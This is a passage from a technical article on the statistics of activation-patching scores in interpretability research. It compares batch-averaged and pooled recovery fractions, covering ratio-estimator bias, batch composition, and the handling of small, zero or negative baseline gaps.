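Real batches will rarely lie exactly on a line, so the intercept of an ordinary least-squares fit can mislead. For example, three batches with gaps of 1, 2 and 3 and effects of 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0 give a fitted line through the origin with slope 0.3, which implies that the batch average equals the pooled score. But the batch fractions are 0.40, 0.20 and 0.33, which average 0.311, while the pooled score is 0.30.

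A weighted fit solves this problem. If each batch's squared error has weight 1/D_b, the errors sum to zero, and so do the errors divided by the gaps. Together, these two conditions remove the scatter around the line from A_c − P_c, so the intercept formula is exact for any data with positive gaps that are not all equal (own derivation). In the three-batch example, the weighted line has slope 0.25 and intercept 0.1. The bracket is 0.611 − 0.5 = 0.111, and multiplying it by the intercept gives the observed difference of 0.011.

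### When the batch average is not "too high"

Jensen's inequality applies only to the average of 1/D_b, so it doesn't by itself show that the average of ratios is too high, though it is often cited as the reason. The average recovery fraction also depends on how the numerator varies with the denominator.

Ogliore and colleagues state the assumption that makes the shorthand true, which is that the numerator and denominator are positive and statistically independent. The expected ratio is then the expected numerator times the expected value of 1/denominator, which must exceed the ratio of the two expected values. For the line, independence means a slope of zero, so a positive numerator means a positive intercept.

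Mass spectrometers count the atoms of two isotopes over many measurement cycles. Laboratories usually computed one ratio per cycle and averaged the ratios. The random errors in the two counts are largely independent, and the average is too high by a relative amount of roughly 1 divided by the mean denominator count per cycle. At 100 counts per cycle the excess is about 1%, and running more cycles does not reduce it. The general formula, which allows for correlated counts, has an additional term that lowers the average when the two counts rise together.

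With patching, there is much less reason to expect the effect and the baseline gap to be independent. Both subtract the logit difference of the same corrupted run, so an unusually low value on one prompt increases both unless the patched or clean value also falls. A component may also restore more on prompts where the clean and corrupted runs are further apart, and it must if its effect is roughly proportional to the gap. Even when the effect increases with the gap, the intercept can be positive or negative, so the direction of the difference between the batch average and the pooled score needs to be measured separately for each component.

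Calling the batch average "too high" also assumes that the pooled score is correct. Ogliore and colleagues could assume this because they wanted the ratio of two underlying abundances, and scatter in the counts was only noise. In patching, variation in the gap across prompts may be a real feature of the model's behaviour, and a researcher may want each prompt to count equally.

### A limit on the difference

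The covariance identity also limits how far apart the scores can be. A covariance equals the correlation between two quantities times both of their standard deviations. Dividing the standard deviation of the batch gaps by their mean gives their coefficient of variation, CV_b(D_b), so the identity becomes

A_c − P_c = −correlation × SD_b(r_cb) × CV_b(D_b).

A correlation lies between −1 and 1, and therefore

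|A_c − P_c| ≤ SD_b(r_cb) × CV_b(D_b).

The first factor measures how much the component's fraction varies between batches. The second measures how much the gap varies relative to its mean. This second factor is the same for every component, and a researcher can compute it from the clean and corrupted runs before patching anything. If either factor is small compared with the differences of interest, the choice of average matters little.

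In the two-batch example, the fractions have a standard deviation of 0.2, and the gaps have a standard deviation of 2 around a mean of 4. The limit is therefore 0.2 × 2/4 = 0.10, which equals the difference between the scores. The difference always equals the limit when there are two batches, because two points with different gaps and different fractions are perfectly correlated. In the three-batch example, the limit is 0.034, about three times the actual difference of 0.011, because the fractions and gaps have a correlation of only −0.33.

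A script may save only the final averages, leaving the standard deviation of the fractions unknown. If all the fractions lie between 0 and 1, their standard deviation cannot exceed 0.5, so the two scores differ by at most half the coefficient of variation of the gaps. For a coefficient of 0.1, the difference is at most 0.05. That may be negligible for a head that scores 0.6, but it could reverse the order of two heads with similar scores.

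In survey statistics, this limit is called the Hartley–Ross inequality. Shalabh derives it for a ratio of sample means in the lecture notes *Ratio and Product Methods of Estimation*, showing that the bias divided by the ratio's standard error is at most the denominator's coefficient of variation. Shalabh also gives the rule of thumb that the bias is negligible relative to the standard error if this coefficient is below 0.1.

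The rule does not directly apply to an average of many batches. The limit uses the standard deviation of single batch fractions, but the standard error of their average is smaller by a factor of √B if the batches are independent random samples. With 100 batches and a coefficient of 0.1, the limit on A_c − P_c is a tenth of the standard deviation, which equals one standard error of the average.

Meng (1993), in *On the absolute bias ratio of ratio estimators*, found the corresponding limit for surveys that compute a separate ratio in each stratum, or subgroup, and combine the ratios. The bias divided by the standard error is at most the square root of the sum of the strata's squared coefficients of variation. For 100 strata with a coefficient of 0.1 each, this limit is again 1. So even when the gaps vary little, the two scores can differ by as much as the standard error of the batch average.

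## How batch size and batch composition change the difference

The two scores differ only to the extent that gaps vary between batches, which depends on how many prompts each batch holds and which ones. If the code shuffles the dataset, larger batches have more similar gaps, so the scores differ less, but if each batch holds only one kind of prompt, increasing the batch size barely reduces the difference.

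### Random batches

If the code shuffles N prompts and cuts them into equal batches of m, each batch is a simple random sample, so every set of m prompts is equally likely to form it. All batches have the same expected recovery fraction, so the expected batch-averaged score equals the expected fraction of any one batch. Each batch's fraction is a ratio of two sample means, Y_cb / D_b, and survey statisticians have worked out the bias of such ratios.

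The distance of one batch's fraction from the pooled score is

r_cb − P_c = (Y_cb − P_c × D_b) / D_b.

Write the batch gap as D_b = D × (1 + u_b), where u_b is its relative deviation from the dataset mean. A Taylor expansion then replaces the division with a sum:

1 / D_b = (1/D) × (1 − u_b + u_b² − …)

The leading term contributes nothing, because Y_cb − P_c × D_b is zero on average over random batches. The term in u_b leaves

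E[A_c] − P_c ≈ [P_c × Var(D_b) − Cov(Y_cb, D_b)] / D².

Let S_d² be the variance of the gap across prompts and S_yd the covariance of effect and gap, both with divisor N − 1. For a random batch of m prompts, the variance of the batch gap is (1 − m/N) × S_d² / m, and the covariance of the batch means has the same form. Therefore

E[A_c] − P_c ≈ (1 − m/N) × (P_c × S_d² − S_yd) / (m × D²).

Lohr's textbook *Sampling* gives this formula for the bias of a ratio estimator. In *Sampling Methodologies with Applications*, Rao (2000) uses the same expansion, drops the terms of order 1/m² and smaller, and concludes that the bias is of order 1/m.

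Doubling the batch size m therefore cuts the expected difference by half, or slightly more because of the factor 1 − m/N. This factor is close to 1 when a batch is a small part of the dataset, and 0 when one batch holds the whole dataset. The number of batches doesn't appear separately in the formula. Adding prompts while keeping m at 8 averages out the random scatter between batches, but each new batch has the same expected error as the old ones.

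In an ordinary least-squares fit of effect on gap across prompts, the slope is S_yd / S_d², so the bracketed term P_c × S_d² − S_yd equals S_d² times the intercept divided by D (own derivation). The intercept therefore determines the sign of the expected difference here too.

For example, a component might have a pooled score of 0.4 on prompts whose gaps have a mean of 3 logits and a standard deviation of 1.5. If its effects average 1.2 logits and are uncorrelated with the gaps, S_yd = 0 and the expected difference is (0.4 × 2.25 / 9) / m = 0.1 / m. This is about 0.0125 for batches of 8, 0.003 for batches of 32 and 0.0008 for batches of 128. If the effects instead have a standard deviation of 0.6 and a correlation of 0.5 with the gaps, S_yd is 0.45 and all three differences are halved.

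These differences matter only relative to the uncertainty already in the pooled score. For a large dataset, the standard error of the pooled score is approximately the standard deviation of y_ci − P_c × d_i, divided by D√N. With uncorrelated effects and 1,024 prompts, that standard deviation is √(0.36 + 0.16 × 2.25) = 0.85, and the standard error is 0.85 / (3 × 32), or about 0.009. In this example, the expected difference exceeds the standard error only for batches of 8. It is about a third of the standard error for batches of 32 and less than a tenth for batches of 128.

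A larger dataset can change that conclusion. With 16,384 prompts, the standard error falls to 0.0022, while the expected difference for batches of 32 stays at 0.003. A researcher who collects more prompts to get a more precise score also needs larger batches.

The formula gives the average difference over shuffles, and a single shuffle can give a different value. In the 1,024-prompt example, the difference for a single shuffle typically deviates from that average by about 0.002 for batches of 8, 0.001 for batches of 32 and 0.0005 for batches of 128 (own derivation, treating the batch means as normally distributed).

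### When the approximation fails

Lohr checks the bias formula on an invented population of eight units. Over all 70 possible samples of four, the exact bias is −0.003178, and the formula gives −0.003126. If we treat the units as prompts, each split into two batches of four consists of one sample and its complement. Each sample appears in exactly one of the 35 possible splits, so the average difference between the two scores over all splits is also −0.003178 (own derivation).

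Individual splits vary far more. Splitting the units in Lohr's listed order, with 1 to 4 in one batch and 5 to 8 in the other, gives fractions of 0.55 and 1.07. Their average is 0.812 and the pooled score is 0.851, a difference of −0.039, which is about twelve times the average difference over random splits. Units 1 to 4 have smaller denominators and smaller fractions, and a loader that kept the listed order would put them in the same batch.

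Even for random batches, dropping the terms in u_b² and higher powers is safe only if the batch gaps stay close to the dataset mean. Lohr asks for samples of more than about 30 and coefficients of variation below 0.1 in both sample means when using her related approximation to the mean squared error. Otherwise, the approximation may severely underestimate the error. In the running example, a batch gap has a coefficient of variation of 0.5 / √m, which is 0.18 for batches of 8 and 0.09 for batches of 32.

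Suppose the gaps follow a gamma distribution, which has only positive values and a long right tail, and the effects are independent of the gaps. With a coefficient of variation of 0.5 and a large dataset, the batch average for batches of size m exceeds the pooled score by a proportion of exactly 1/(4m − 1), compared with 1/(4m) under the approximation (own derivation). For a pooled score of 0.4, the exact difference is 0.0129 for batches of 8, and the approximation gives 0.0125. For batches of one, the figures are 0.133 and 0.100.

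The difference can be much larger for other distributions. The series for 1/D_b converges only if the batch gap lies between 0 and 2D, and a single batch with a gap close to zero can outweigh all the others.

### Sorted batches

Datasets often keep similar prompts together. A script may generate all the prompts from one template (a sentence frame with slots for names or nouns) before starting the next, or group prompts of similar length to reduce padding. If the loader keeps that order, each batch is a sample from one part of the dataset instead of the whole.

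Survey statisticians call such parts strata. *Sampling Techniques* (Cochran, 1977) describes stratified sampling as dividing the population into non-overlapping groups that together make up the whole, then drawing a separate sample from each. The estimate of the population mean is the average of the stratum means, weighted by N_h / N, where N_h is the number of units in stratum h.

Stratified sampling is usually used to make estimates more precise. If units within a stratum are alike, a small sample describes the stratum well. Cochran gives an example of estimating the total population of 64 American cities from a sample of 24. Simple random sampling has a standard error of 2,365 thousand people. Separating the 16 largest cities from the other 48, and sampling both groups in proportion to the number of cities in each, reduces the standard error to 1,372 thousand.

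Batches of similar prompts are a problem for the batch-averaged score because the mean gap then varies more from batch to batch. Suppose the 1,024 prompts of the running example come from two templates with 512 prompts each. The mean gap is 2 in template A and 4 in template B, and the mean effect is 1.2 logits in both. The overall mean gap is still 3, and the pooled score is still 0.40. But the component restores 0.60 of the gap in template A and 0.30 in template B, which average 0.45.

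The table compares the expected differences when the code shuffles the prompts and when it fills each batch from one template. We derived these values using the approximation within each template and keeping the overall standard deviation at 1.5.

| Batch size | Shuffled | One template per batch |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0124 | 0.063 |
| 32 | 0.0030 | 0.053 |
| 128 | 0.0007 | 0.051 |
| 512 | 0.0001 | 0.050 |

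The part of the sorted difference that comes from random variation within templates disappears as the batches grow. The remaining 0.05 comes from the covariance between the templates' recovery fractions and their gaps. It is more than five times the standard error of 0.009 and persists until a batch is large enough to include both templates.

Sorting prompts by difficulty can make the difference larger than shuffling them does. If difficulty closely tracks the baseline gap, every batch contains prompts with nearly equal gaps, so dividing by the batch gap is almost the same as dividing by each prompt's own gap. The batch average then approaches the per-prompt average even for fairly large batches. With gamma-distributed gaps and effects independent of them, the batch average is about 0.53 for 32 sorted batches of 32 prompts and about 0.403 when the same prompts are shuffled (own calculation).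 Sorting by length has a similar effect only to the extent that length predicts the gap or the recovery fraction.

Batch composition can also make the difference smaller than in random batches. If every batch takes half its prompts at random from each template, the contrast between templates no longer adds to the variation in batch gaps. In the example, the expected difference for batches of 8 falls from 0.0125 to about 0.007 (own derivation). Cochran calls the corresponding survey design proportional allocation, because each stratum makes up the same share of the sample as of the population.

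### Separate and combined ratio estimators

Surveys that use both strata and ratios have two standard estimators. Suppose a researcher patches only a sample of the prompts in each template but knows every baseline gap from the clean and corrupted runs. For template h, let ȳ_h and d̄_h be the sample means of effect and gap, and let D_h be the known mean gap over all its prompts. The mean effect over the dataset can then be estimated in either of these ways:

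- separate ratio estimator: Σ_h (N_h / N) × (ȳ_h / d̄_h) × D_h
- combined ratio estimator: D × [Σ_h (N_h / N) × ȳ_h] / [Σ_h (N_h / N) × d̄_h]

The separate estimator computes a ratio for each template, multiplies it by that template's known gap to convert it back to logits, and adds the results. The combined estimator averages the effects and the gaps over the templates, then divides the average effect by the average gap. The separate estimator suits templates whose ratios really differ, but each ratio has its own small-sample bias, so every template needs a reasonably large sample. The combined estimator can work with smaller samples per template because it uses only one ratio.

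Dividing either estimate by D gives a recovery fraction for the dataset. If the researcher has patched every prompt, the sample means equal the template means, and both fractions equal the pooled score (own derivation). In the two-template example, the separate estimator gives (0.60 × 2 + 0.30 × 4) / 2 = 1.2 logits, and dividing by D = 3 gives a recovery fraction of 0.40.

The batch-averaged score is 0.45, the direct average of 0.60 and 0.30, because the fractions are not converted back into logits first. Like the separate estimator, it divides within each group, but it estimates the average fraction per batch rather than the fraction of the dataset's total gap.

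### Templates that engage different circuits

How much circuits differ between templates depends on the model. Wu and colleagues tested whether language models use the same circuit for a task when the wording changes. They used their CEAP method to find a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts from a task, written in different templates. They then compared the circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. It ranges from 0 for circuits with no shared edges to 1 for identical circuits.

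One task was subject-verb agreement, in which the model continues an opening such as "The book on the table" and should prefer a singular verb. In GPT-2 small, the templates separated into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but had almost no overlap between groups. Wu and colleagues chose a circuit size at which mean unfaithfulness fell below 0.2, so having circuits too small to do the task does not fully explain the low overlap.

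Indirect object identification was harder to capture with few edges. In GPT-2 small, mean unfaithfulness stayed above 0.2 even with 6,000 edges, about a fifth of the total. The circuits still differed by template in GPT-2 small, as they did in Pythia-160M.

Overlap was higher, though far from complete, in small models trained on code. Gao and colleagues built these models in 2025 to test whether forcing most weights to zero makes circuits easier to interpret, and Wu and colleagues reused them for two tasks. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and the other is to continue correctly after the Python keyword "else" or "elif". The table gives the average Jaccard index between prompts from different templates, for circuits with about 5.2% of all edges.

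| Task | Sparse models | Dense models |
|---|---|---|
| Closing quotation mark | 0.21–0.34 | 0.37–0.38 |
| "else" or "elif" | 0.32–0.45 | 0.39–0.42 |

Two random circuits of that size would have an index of about 0.03, so the templates clearly share part of their circuits. But at an index of 0.37, two circuits of equal size share only 54% of their edges (own calculations). Among the sparse models, overlap between the template circuits rose as the number of nonzero weights fell, but so did overlap between unrelated tasks. Wu and colleagues therefore found no strong evidence that sparsity had merged the template circuits into one.

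They also tested one prompt's circuit on another prompt. The circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" had 712 edges and the one for "The teachers the parent" had 754, with a Jaccard index of 0.126 between them. On the teachers prompt, the full model gave the correct verb forms 0.12 more probability than the wrong ones, and the prompt's own circuit preserved a difference of 0.07. With the senators circuit, the difference became −0.22, so the model favoured the wrong form.

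A pair of prompts can't show how often such reversals happen, but the broader pattern of low overlap is a reason to treat templates as strata. A component in only one template group's circuit tends to have a large recovery fraction for that group and a small one for the others. If each batch holds one template, the batch fractions differ widely.

Templates with different circuits separate the two scores only if their gaps also differ. Templates A and B, for example, have mean gaps of 2 and 4. A head that restores 60% of the gap in A and nothing in B has a pooled score of 0.20, while one that restores 60% in B and nothing in A has a pooled score of 0.40. With one template per batch and large batches, both heads have a batch-averaged score of 0.30. If the templates had equal gaps, both pooled scores would also be 0.30.

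Templates also affect the standard error used to judge the difference. The standard error of 0.009 was calculated as if the 1,024 prompts were independent draws. Prompts from the same template resemble one another, so if the templates are a sample of possible wordings, the dataset contains less evidence than 1,024 independent prompts would.

Lohr illustrates this with oak seedlings that Diann Peart counted under ten trees on Santa Cruz Island, California. Of 206 seedlings alive in 1992, 61 survived to 1994, a rate of 29.6%. Treating the seedlings as independent gives a standard error of 3.2 percentage points. But seedlings under the same tree share light, rainfall and predators, and treating the trees as the sampled units gives a standard error of 11.5 points.

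### A short last batch

The calculations so far assume equal batches, but datasets rarely divide evenly. With a batch size of 64, a dataset of 1,000 prompts makes 15 full batches and a last batch of 40. A plain average weights each of the 16 batches equally, so the last batch gets 6.25% of the weight with only 4% of the prompts. Each prompt in the last batch has a weight of 1/640, which is 1.6 times the 1/1,024 given to a prompt in a full batch.

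Survey weights deal with the same problem. If a survey samples 200 of 1,600 men and 200 of 400 women, Lohr gives each sampled man a weight of 8 and each sampled woman a weight of 2, the number of people each represents. Cochran calls a sample self-weighting when it includes the same fraction of every stratum, so that a plain average is correct. A patching run over the whole dataset includes every prompt once, so every prompt should get the same weight.

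If the baseline is fixed, weighting each batch's score by n_b / N recovers the pooled score, as in the earlier four-prompt example. Here n_b is the number of prompts in batch b and N is the total number of prompts, so each full batch gets a weight of 0.064 and the last batch gets 0.040.

When the code divides by each batch's own gap, weighting batches by size instead of equally lowers the score by 0.0225 times the amount by which the last batch's fraction exceeds the average of the others (own derivation). If the prompts are shuffled, the fraction for a batch of 40 in the running example typically differs from that average by about 0.045, so the correction is about 0.001. If the file is sorted and the last batch contains a template whose fraction is 0.5 higher, the correction is 0.011.

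A very short last batch can distort the score more. With 961 prompts and a batch size of 64, the last batch contains a single prompt, and that prompt's recovery fraction gets a sixteenth of the weight in the score.

The oak seedlings show how much the average can be distorted when group sizes vary widely. In 1992, the trees had between 0 and 76 seedlings each. The nine trees that had seedlings had an average survival rate of 50%, compared with 29.6% for all the seedlings together (own calculation). Three trees with only one or two seedlings had a survival rate of 100%, and each counts as much in the average as the tree with 76.

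Weighting each tree by its number of seedlings brings the average back to 29.6%, because every seedling adds 1 to its tree's denominator. But prompts add different amounts to a batch's gap, so weighting batches by size doesn't generally recover the pooled score. In the four-prompt example, putting the first three prompts in one batch and the last in another gives recovery fractions of 4.8 / 14 = 0.343 and 0.6 / 1 = 0.600.

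| Batches weighted by | Weight of batch of three | Weight of batch of one | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (plain average) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.471 |
| Number of prompts | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.407 |
| Total baseline gap | 0.933 | 0.067 | 0.360 |

Only the last row matches the pooled score of 0.36. Size weights remove the extra influence that prompt 4 had from being in a small batch, but not the influence it has from being in a batch with a small gap. To remove both, each batch again needs a weight equal to its share of the total gap, which now depends on its size as well:

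w_b = (n_b × D_b) / (Σ_b n_b × D_b)

When all batches have the same mean gap, these weights reduce to n_b / N, and size weights are enough.

Some scripts drop the incomplete batch instead. The remaining batches then have equal sizes, but their gaps can still differ, and the average leaves out 40 of the 1,000 prompts. If the file is sorted by template, all 40 may come from the same template.

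## Small, zero and negative baseline gaps

The formulas for random batches work only while batch gaps stay well away from zero, and one unusual prompt can break that condition. Suppose that on 99 of 100 prompts the baseline gap is 3 logits and patching a head restores 1.2 logits, a recovery fraction of 0.40. On the last prompt the gap between the clean and corrupted runs is only 0.01 logits, but the patch still adds 0.5, so the recovery fraction is 0.5 / 0.01 = 50. The per-prompt average is then (99 × 0.40 + 50) / 100 = 0.896, while the pooled score is 119.3 / 297.01 = 0.402.

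The per-prompt average is also very sensitive to the exact value of the small gap. If the gap were 0.02, the average would be 0.646, and if the gap were −0.01, the average would be −0.104. The pooled score is 0.402 in all three cases.

A small gap distorts the normalized score only if the patching effect doesn't shrink in proportion. An effect of 0.004 on the last prompt would have given a fraction of 0.40, like the other prompts. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) reports this problem with one of its scoring functions, which squeezes scores into a narrow range, so that near-zero denominators turn tiny changes into very large recovery percentages.

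Baseline gaps are larger in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), which averages per-prompt fractions with a mean denominator of 10–13 logits. The mean doesn't show how small the smallest gap is, though. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), which patches models that read bar charts, checks the smallest gap and reports none below 0.000001. This rules out division by zero, but some gaps could still be as small as 0.01.

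### Why more prompts do not help

If no baseline gap in a finite dataset is exactly zero, the per-prompt average is finite. But the average converges as the dataset grows only if the recovery fraction has a finite mean over the distribution the prompts are drawn from, which depends on how often gaps are close to zero.

Vila, Nakano and Castro (2026), in *Tail representations for absolute, signed-power, inverse, and logarithmic moments*, give a condition for 1/X to have a finite mean when X is a positive variable. If the probability that X is below t shrinks like t^α as t approaches zero, the mean is finite only when α is greater than 1. If gaps have a positive density at zero, this probability is roughly proportional to t for small t, so α = 1 and the mean of the inverse gap is infinite. Khuri and Casella (2002), in *The existence of the first negative moment revisited*, use a comparison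 test for integrals to decide when this mean exists.

Gaps between 0.001 and 0.01 are a tenth as common as gaps between 0.01 and 0.1, but their reciprocals are ten times as large. Both ranges therefore contribute equally to the mean of 1/d, as does each tenfold range below them.

If gaps can also be negative, the mean is undefined because it has an infinite positive part and an infinite negative part, and, as Vila and colleagues note, one cannot be subtracted from the other. *The Quotient of Normal Random Variables* (2018) proves that when two normally distributed quantities have a correlation below 1, the density of their ratio falls only as 1/x², whatever their means and variances. This is too slow for the ratio to have a mean.

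If the gaps in the earlier example (mean 3, standard deviation 1.5) are normally distributed, about 2.3% of them are negative. With every effect set to 1.2 logits, the per-prompt average in large datasets centres on 0.51, and only half of all datasets give a value between about 0.38 and 0.65 (own derivation). That range is the same for ten thousand prompts as for a million, whereas the pooled score converges to 0.40.

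### How batching helps, and how negative gaps undo it

When all gaps are positive, even small batches prevent most of the problems caused by tiny gaps. A batch of two has a tiny mean gap only if both gaps are tiny, which is much rarer than one tiny gap. An appendix to *Free-Knot Spline Approximation of Stochastic Processes* proves the general result for independent positive variables. With a positive density at zero, the mean of 1/D_b is finite for batches of two or more, and it approaches 1/D as the batches grow. In the 100-prompt example, batches of two give 0.403 instead of 0.896.

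Negative gaps remove this guarantee. A gap is negative when the logit difference is lower on the clean prompt than on the corrupted one, which usually means the model answered the clean prompt wrongly. If the corrupted logit difference is near zero, as when a third name replaces the repeated one, a negative gap means the model prefers the wrong name on the clean prompt. However, a wrong answer can still produce a positive gap. If the clean logit difference is −0.5 and the corrupted one is −3, the model is wrong on the clean prompt but the gap is +2.5.

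On a prompt with a negative gap, the recovery fraction and the effect have opposite signs. If the gap is −2.5, a head that adds 0.5 logits in favour of the right name scores −0.20, and a head that subtracts 1 logit scores 0.40. The second head restores the clean run's behaviour, which is wrong on this prompt. Averaging these fractions with those from positive-gap prompts mixes support for the right answer with support for the wrong one.

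In a batch, negative gaps also cancel positive ones. Suppose one prompt has a gap of 3 and an effect of 1.2, and another has a gap of −2.9 and an effect of 0.5. Neither gap is small, and the separate fractions are 0.40 and −0.17. Dividing the total effect by the total gap gives 1.7 / 0.1 = 17. If the second gap were −3.1, the result would be −17. Each prompt's fraction is again weighted by its share of the total gap, but one weight is negative here, so the result can lie far outside the range of the individual fractions.

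How often this happens depends on the mean gap relative to its spread. In the normal example, the probability that a batch has a negative mean gap is 2.3% for one prompt, 0.23% for two, 0.003% for four and about one in 130 million for eight (own calculation). The batch fraction still has no finite mean, but with batches of eight this would not show up in any realistic number of batches. If the mean gap were 0.5 with the same standard deviation, it would be negative in 17% of batches of eight and 3% of batches of 32. Batching therefore protects well against small denominators on tasks the model does well, but is much less reliable when the model is close to chance.

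The argument from Jensen's inequality also fails when batch gaps have different signs. For gaps of −1 and 3, the mean of 1/D_b is −0.33 while 1/D is 1, so the factor multiplying the intercept is negative instead of positive. The covariance identity still holds as long as neither the dataset's mean gap nor any batch gap is zero.

### Extreme scores on single prompts

Small gaps also explain the extreme unfaithfulness scores that Wu and colleagues found on single prompts. Unfaithfulness is a circuit's error divided by the size of the gap. Their main example is subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, with prompts like "The teachers from the parents", where the corrupted prompt makes the first noun singular. The metric is the probability of plural verbs minus that of singular verbs.

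They searched for a separate circuit for each prompt, with a target of 826 edges, so a poor score could not come from averaging edge scores over dissimilar prompts. Most prompts had low unfaithfulness, but one, sample 78, scored about 20, which means the circuit's behaviour on that prompt was about 21 or −19 times the model's.

Adding edges did not steadily improve the score either. On sample 78, unfaithfulness was 0.267 with 31 edges but rose to around 80 at a larger size. A difference between two probabilities lies between −1 and 1, so the circuit's error cannot exceed 2, and a score of 80 implies a baseline gap of at most 0.025 (own derivation). Wu and colleagues say the low early value was probably a coincidence, since a small circuit can match the model on one input while computing something quite different. To reduce this noise, they defined pessimistic unfaithfulness as the worst value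 at a given circuit size or any larger size they evaluated.

They then checked how two versions of the error varied with the size of the model's gap. Pessimistic unfaithfulness was higher on prompts with smaller gaps, but the unnormalized error, which is the difference between the circuit's metric and the model's, tended to be lower. So the circuits with the worst normalized scores were often among the closest to the model in absolute terms.

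Dividing by the gap would produce some of the first correlation even if raw errors were unrelated to gaps. The second correlation shows that raw errors grow with the gap, and the two together imply that they grow less than proportionally. Wu and colleagues explain this by selective contribution scaling, in which the most important edges contribute much more on prompts with a strong response than on prompts with a weak one, while the contributions of the many minor edges barely change.

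An invented example shows how this produces both correlations. Suppose the edges in a circuit contribute 0.50 to the gap on a strong prompt and the omitted edges contribute 0.05. On a weak prompt, the circuit's edges contribute 0.02 and the omitted edges contribute 0.04.

| Prompt | Full gap | Circuit's share | Raw error | Unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.55 | 91% | 0.05 | 0.09 |
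| Weak | 0.06 | 33% | 0.04 | 0.67 |

Unfaithfulness can reach values such as 20 only if contributions also cancel. For example, if a circuit has a behaviour of 0.21 and the omitted edges contribute −0.20, the model's gap is 0.01 and the circuit's unfaithfulness is 20.

The evidence for this account is a chain of rank correlations. Prompts with smaller gaps tended to have scores spread more evenly across edges. When scores were spread more evenly, a circuit of fixed size tended to capture a smaller share of the total score, and a smaller share went with higher unfaithfulness. Wu and colleagues found the same trends across templates for subject-verb agreement, indirect objects and year comparison, in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. They also checked the pattern directly by comparing sample 78 with sample 79, which has the same template and a much larger gap.

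Many of the correlations were not statistically significant, which Wu and colleagues attribute to templates where nearly all circuits were already faithful. One template had only 11 prompts. In the year task, raw error rose with the gap and then fell, so for that comparison the researchers kept only the lower 70% of each template's range of gaps. The account assumes that edges keep roughly the same order of importance from prompt to prompt. The correlations come from comparing prompts, so they don't show what would happen if the gap on a given prompt changed.

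If patching effects scale in the same way, and the contributions of a set of edges are each linear in the gap and add up to it, then their intercepts must add up to zero. Selective scaling gives the major edges as a group a negative intercept and the minor ones a positive intercept, so batch averaging would understate the major edges and overstate the minor ones relative to the pooled score (own derivation). Wu and colleagues take the extreme values as a reason to pool.

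### Guards and what they estimate

Researchers guard against dividing by small, zero or negative gaps in several ways, most of which change the quantity being estimated. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) notes that floors under the denominator "define different, regularized statistics". The table shows the per-prompt average under common guards. In both columns, 99 prompts have a gap of 3 and an effect of 1.2, and the remaining prompt has an effect of 0.5. That prompt's gap is 0.01 in one column, where we assume the model answers correctly, and −2.5 in the other, where we assume it answers wrongly.

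| Guard | Odd gap 0.01 | Odd gap −2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.896 | 0.394 |
| Absolute gap, with exact zeros replaced by 1 | 0.896 | 0.398 |
| Add 0.1 to every gap | 0.429 | 0.381 |
| Raise gaps below 0.1 to 0.1 | 0.446 | 0.446 |
| Clip each fraction to between 0 and 1 | 0.406 | 0.396 |
| Replace values beyond the 5th and 95th percentiles | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| Drop prompts with a gap smaller than 0.05 in size | 0.400 | 0.394 |
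| Drop prompts the model gets wrong | 0.896 | 0.400 |
| Pooled score, no guard | 0.402 | 0.405 |

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso used the absolute value of the baseline gap in their Mamba code because maximizing the ordinary score would make the model more wrong on prompts it already gets wrong. With the absolute value, a positive score always means movement towards the right answer. But a patch that fully restores the clean run then scores −1 instead of 1 on a prompt with a negative gap. The Mamba model answers about 96% of the prompts correctly. If every error had a negative gap, fully restoring the clean run on all prompts would score 0.92 on average (own calculation).

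Replacing a zero gap with 1 prevents a crash but doesn't fix the problem with near-zero gaps. With this replacement, an effect of 0.5 scores 0.5 at a gap of 0 and 50 at a gap of 0.01. Exact zeros can occur through rounding. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so close values can round to the same number.

The absolute value can make that problem worse, because extreme fractions from small positive and small negative gaps no longer partly offset each other. A component with positive effects gets only positive extremes, so in the normal example its per-prompt average would tend to rise by about 0.2 with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts (own derivation).

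Adding 0.000001 to the denominator also prevents a crash in most cases, but it changes the average of 0.896 by only 0.00005. A constant large enough to change the average noticeably also biases the ordinary prompts. Adding 0.1, for example, lowers their fractions from 0.400 to 0.387. A floor leaves large positive gaps unchanged, but a plain floor of 0.1 also raises a gap of −2.5 to 0.1, which changes the odd prompt's fraction from −0.20 to 5. Applying the floor to the absolute gap avoids this problem, but the result still depends on the floor chosen. In the normal example, each tenfold reduction in a small floor adds about 0.2 to the expected average (own derivation).

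*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), which traces how language models use a source's credentials when they estimate a number, clips values beyond the 5th and 95th percentiles to those percentiles, citing near-zero denominators. This limits any one value's influence, but it also removes real effects that are rare. A head that restores the whole gap on 3 prompts out of 100 and nothing on the others has an average of 0.03, which becomes 0 after clipping. Clipping to between 0 and 1 removes negative components altogether, so a head that scores −0.20 on every prompt ends up at 0.

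**Dropping small gaps.** *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) studies where a model begins to act on its estimate of a conversation partner's expertise. It measures recovery as the change in the confidence of a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations. The analysis excludes any cell (a combination of a layer and a conversational turn) where the two baselines differ by less than 0.05, which removes 20.1% of the cells. An advantage of such a cut-off is that, when components are compared on the same prompts, it removes the same prompts for every component, because the gap doesn't depend on the component. The score then describes only the prompts where the corruption made a clear difference.

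Another filter keeps only prompts that the clean model answers correctly. It removes many negative gaps but keeps prompts that the model barely gets right, however small the gap. The authorship study combines this filter with a new measure, rank recovery, which is the proportion of cases ranked correctly by the clean model in which the patched model also ranks the matching text above the non-matching one. This avoids dividing by small gaps, but it ignores partial recovery. A patch that raises a score difference from −3 to −1.2 counts as a failure.

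The pooled score needs a guard only if the total gap is close to zero. Shih and colleagues found that their own denominator was positive in every bootstrap resample.

### What dropping errors hides

A score that excludes the prompts a model gets wrong covers only part of the model's behaviour. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested whether circuits reproduce the model's wrong answers as well as its right ones. They ran GPT-2 small on 100,000 indirect-object prompts and found 884 errors. They then compared each circuit's choice of name with the model's, separately for the prompts the model got right and those it got wrong.

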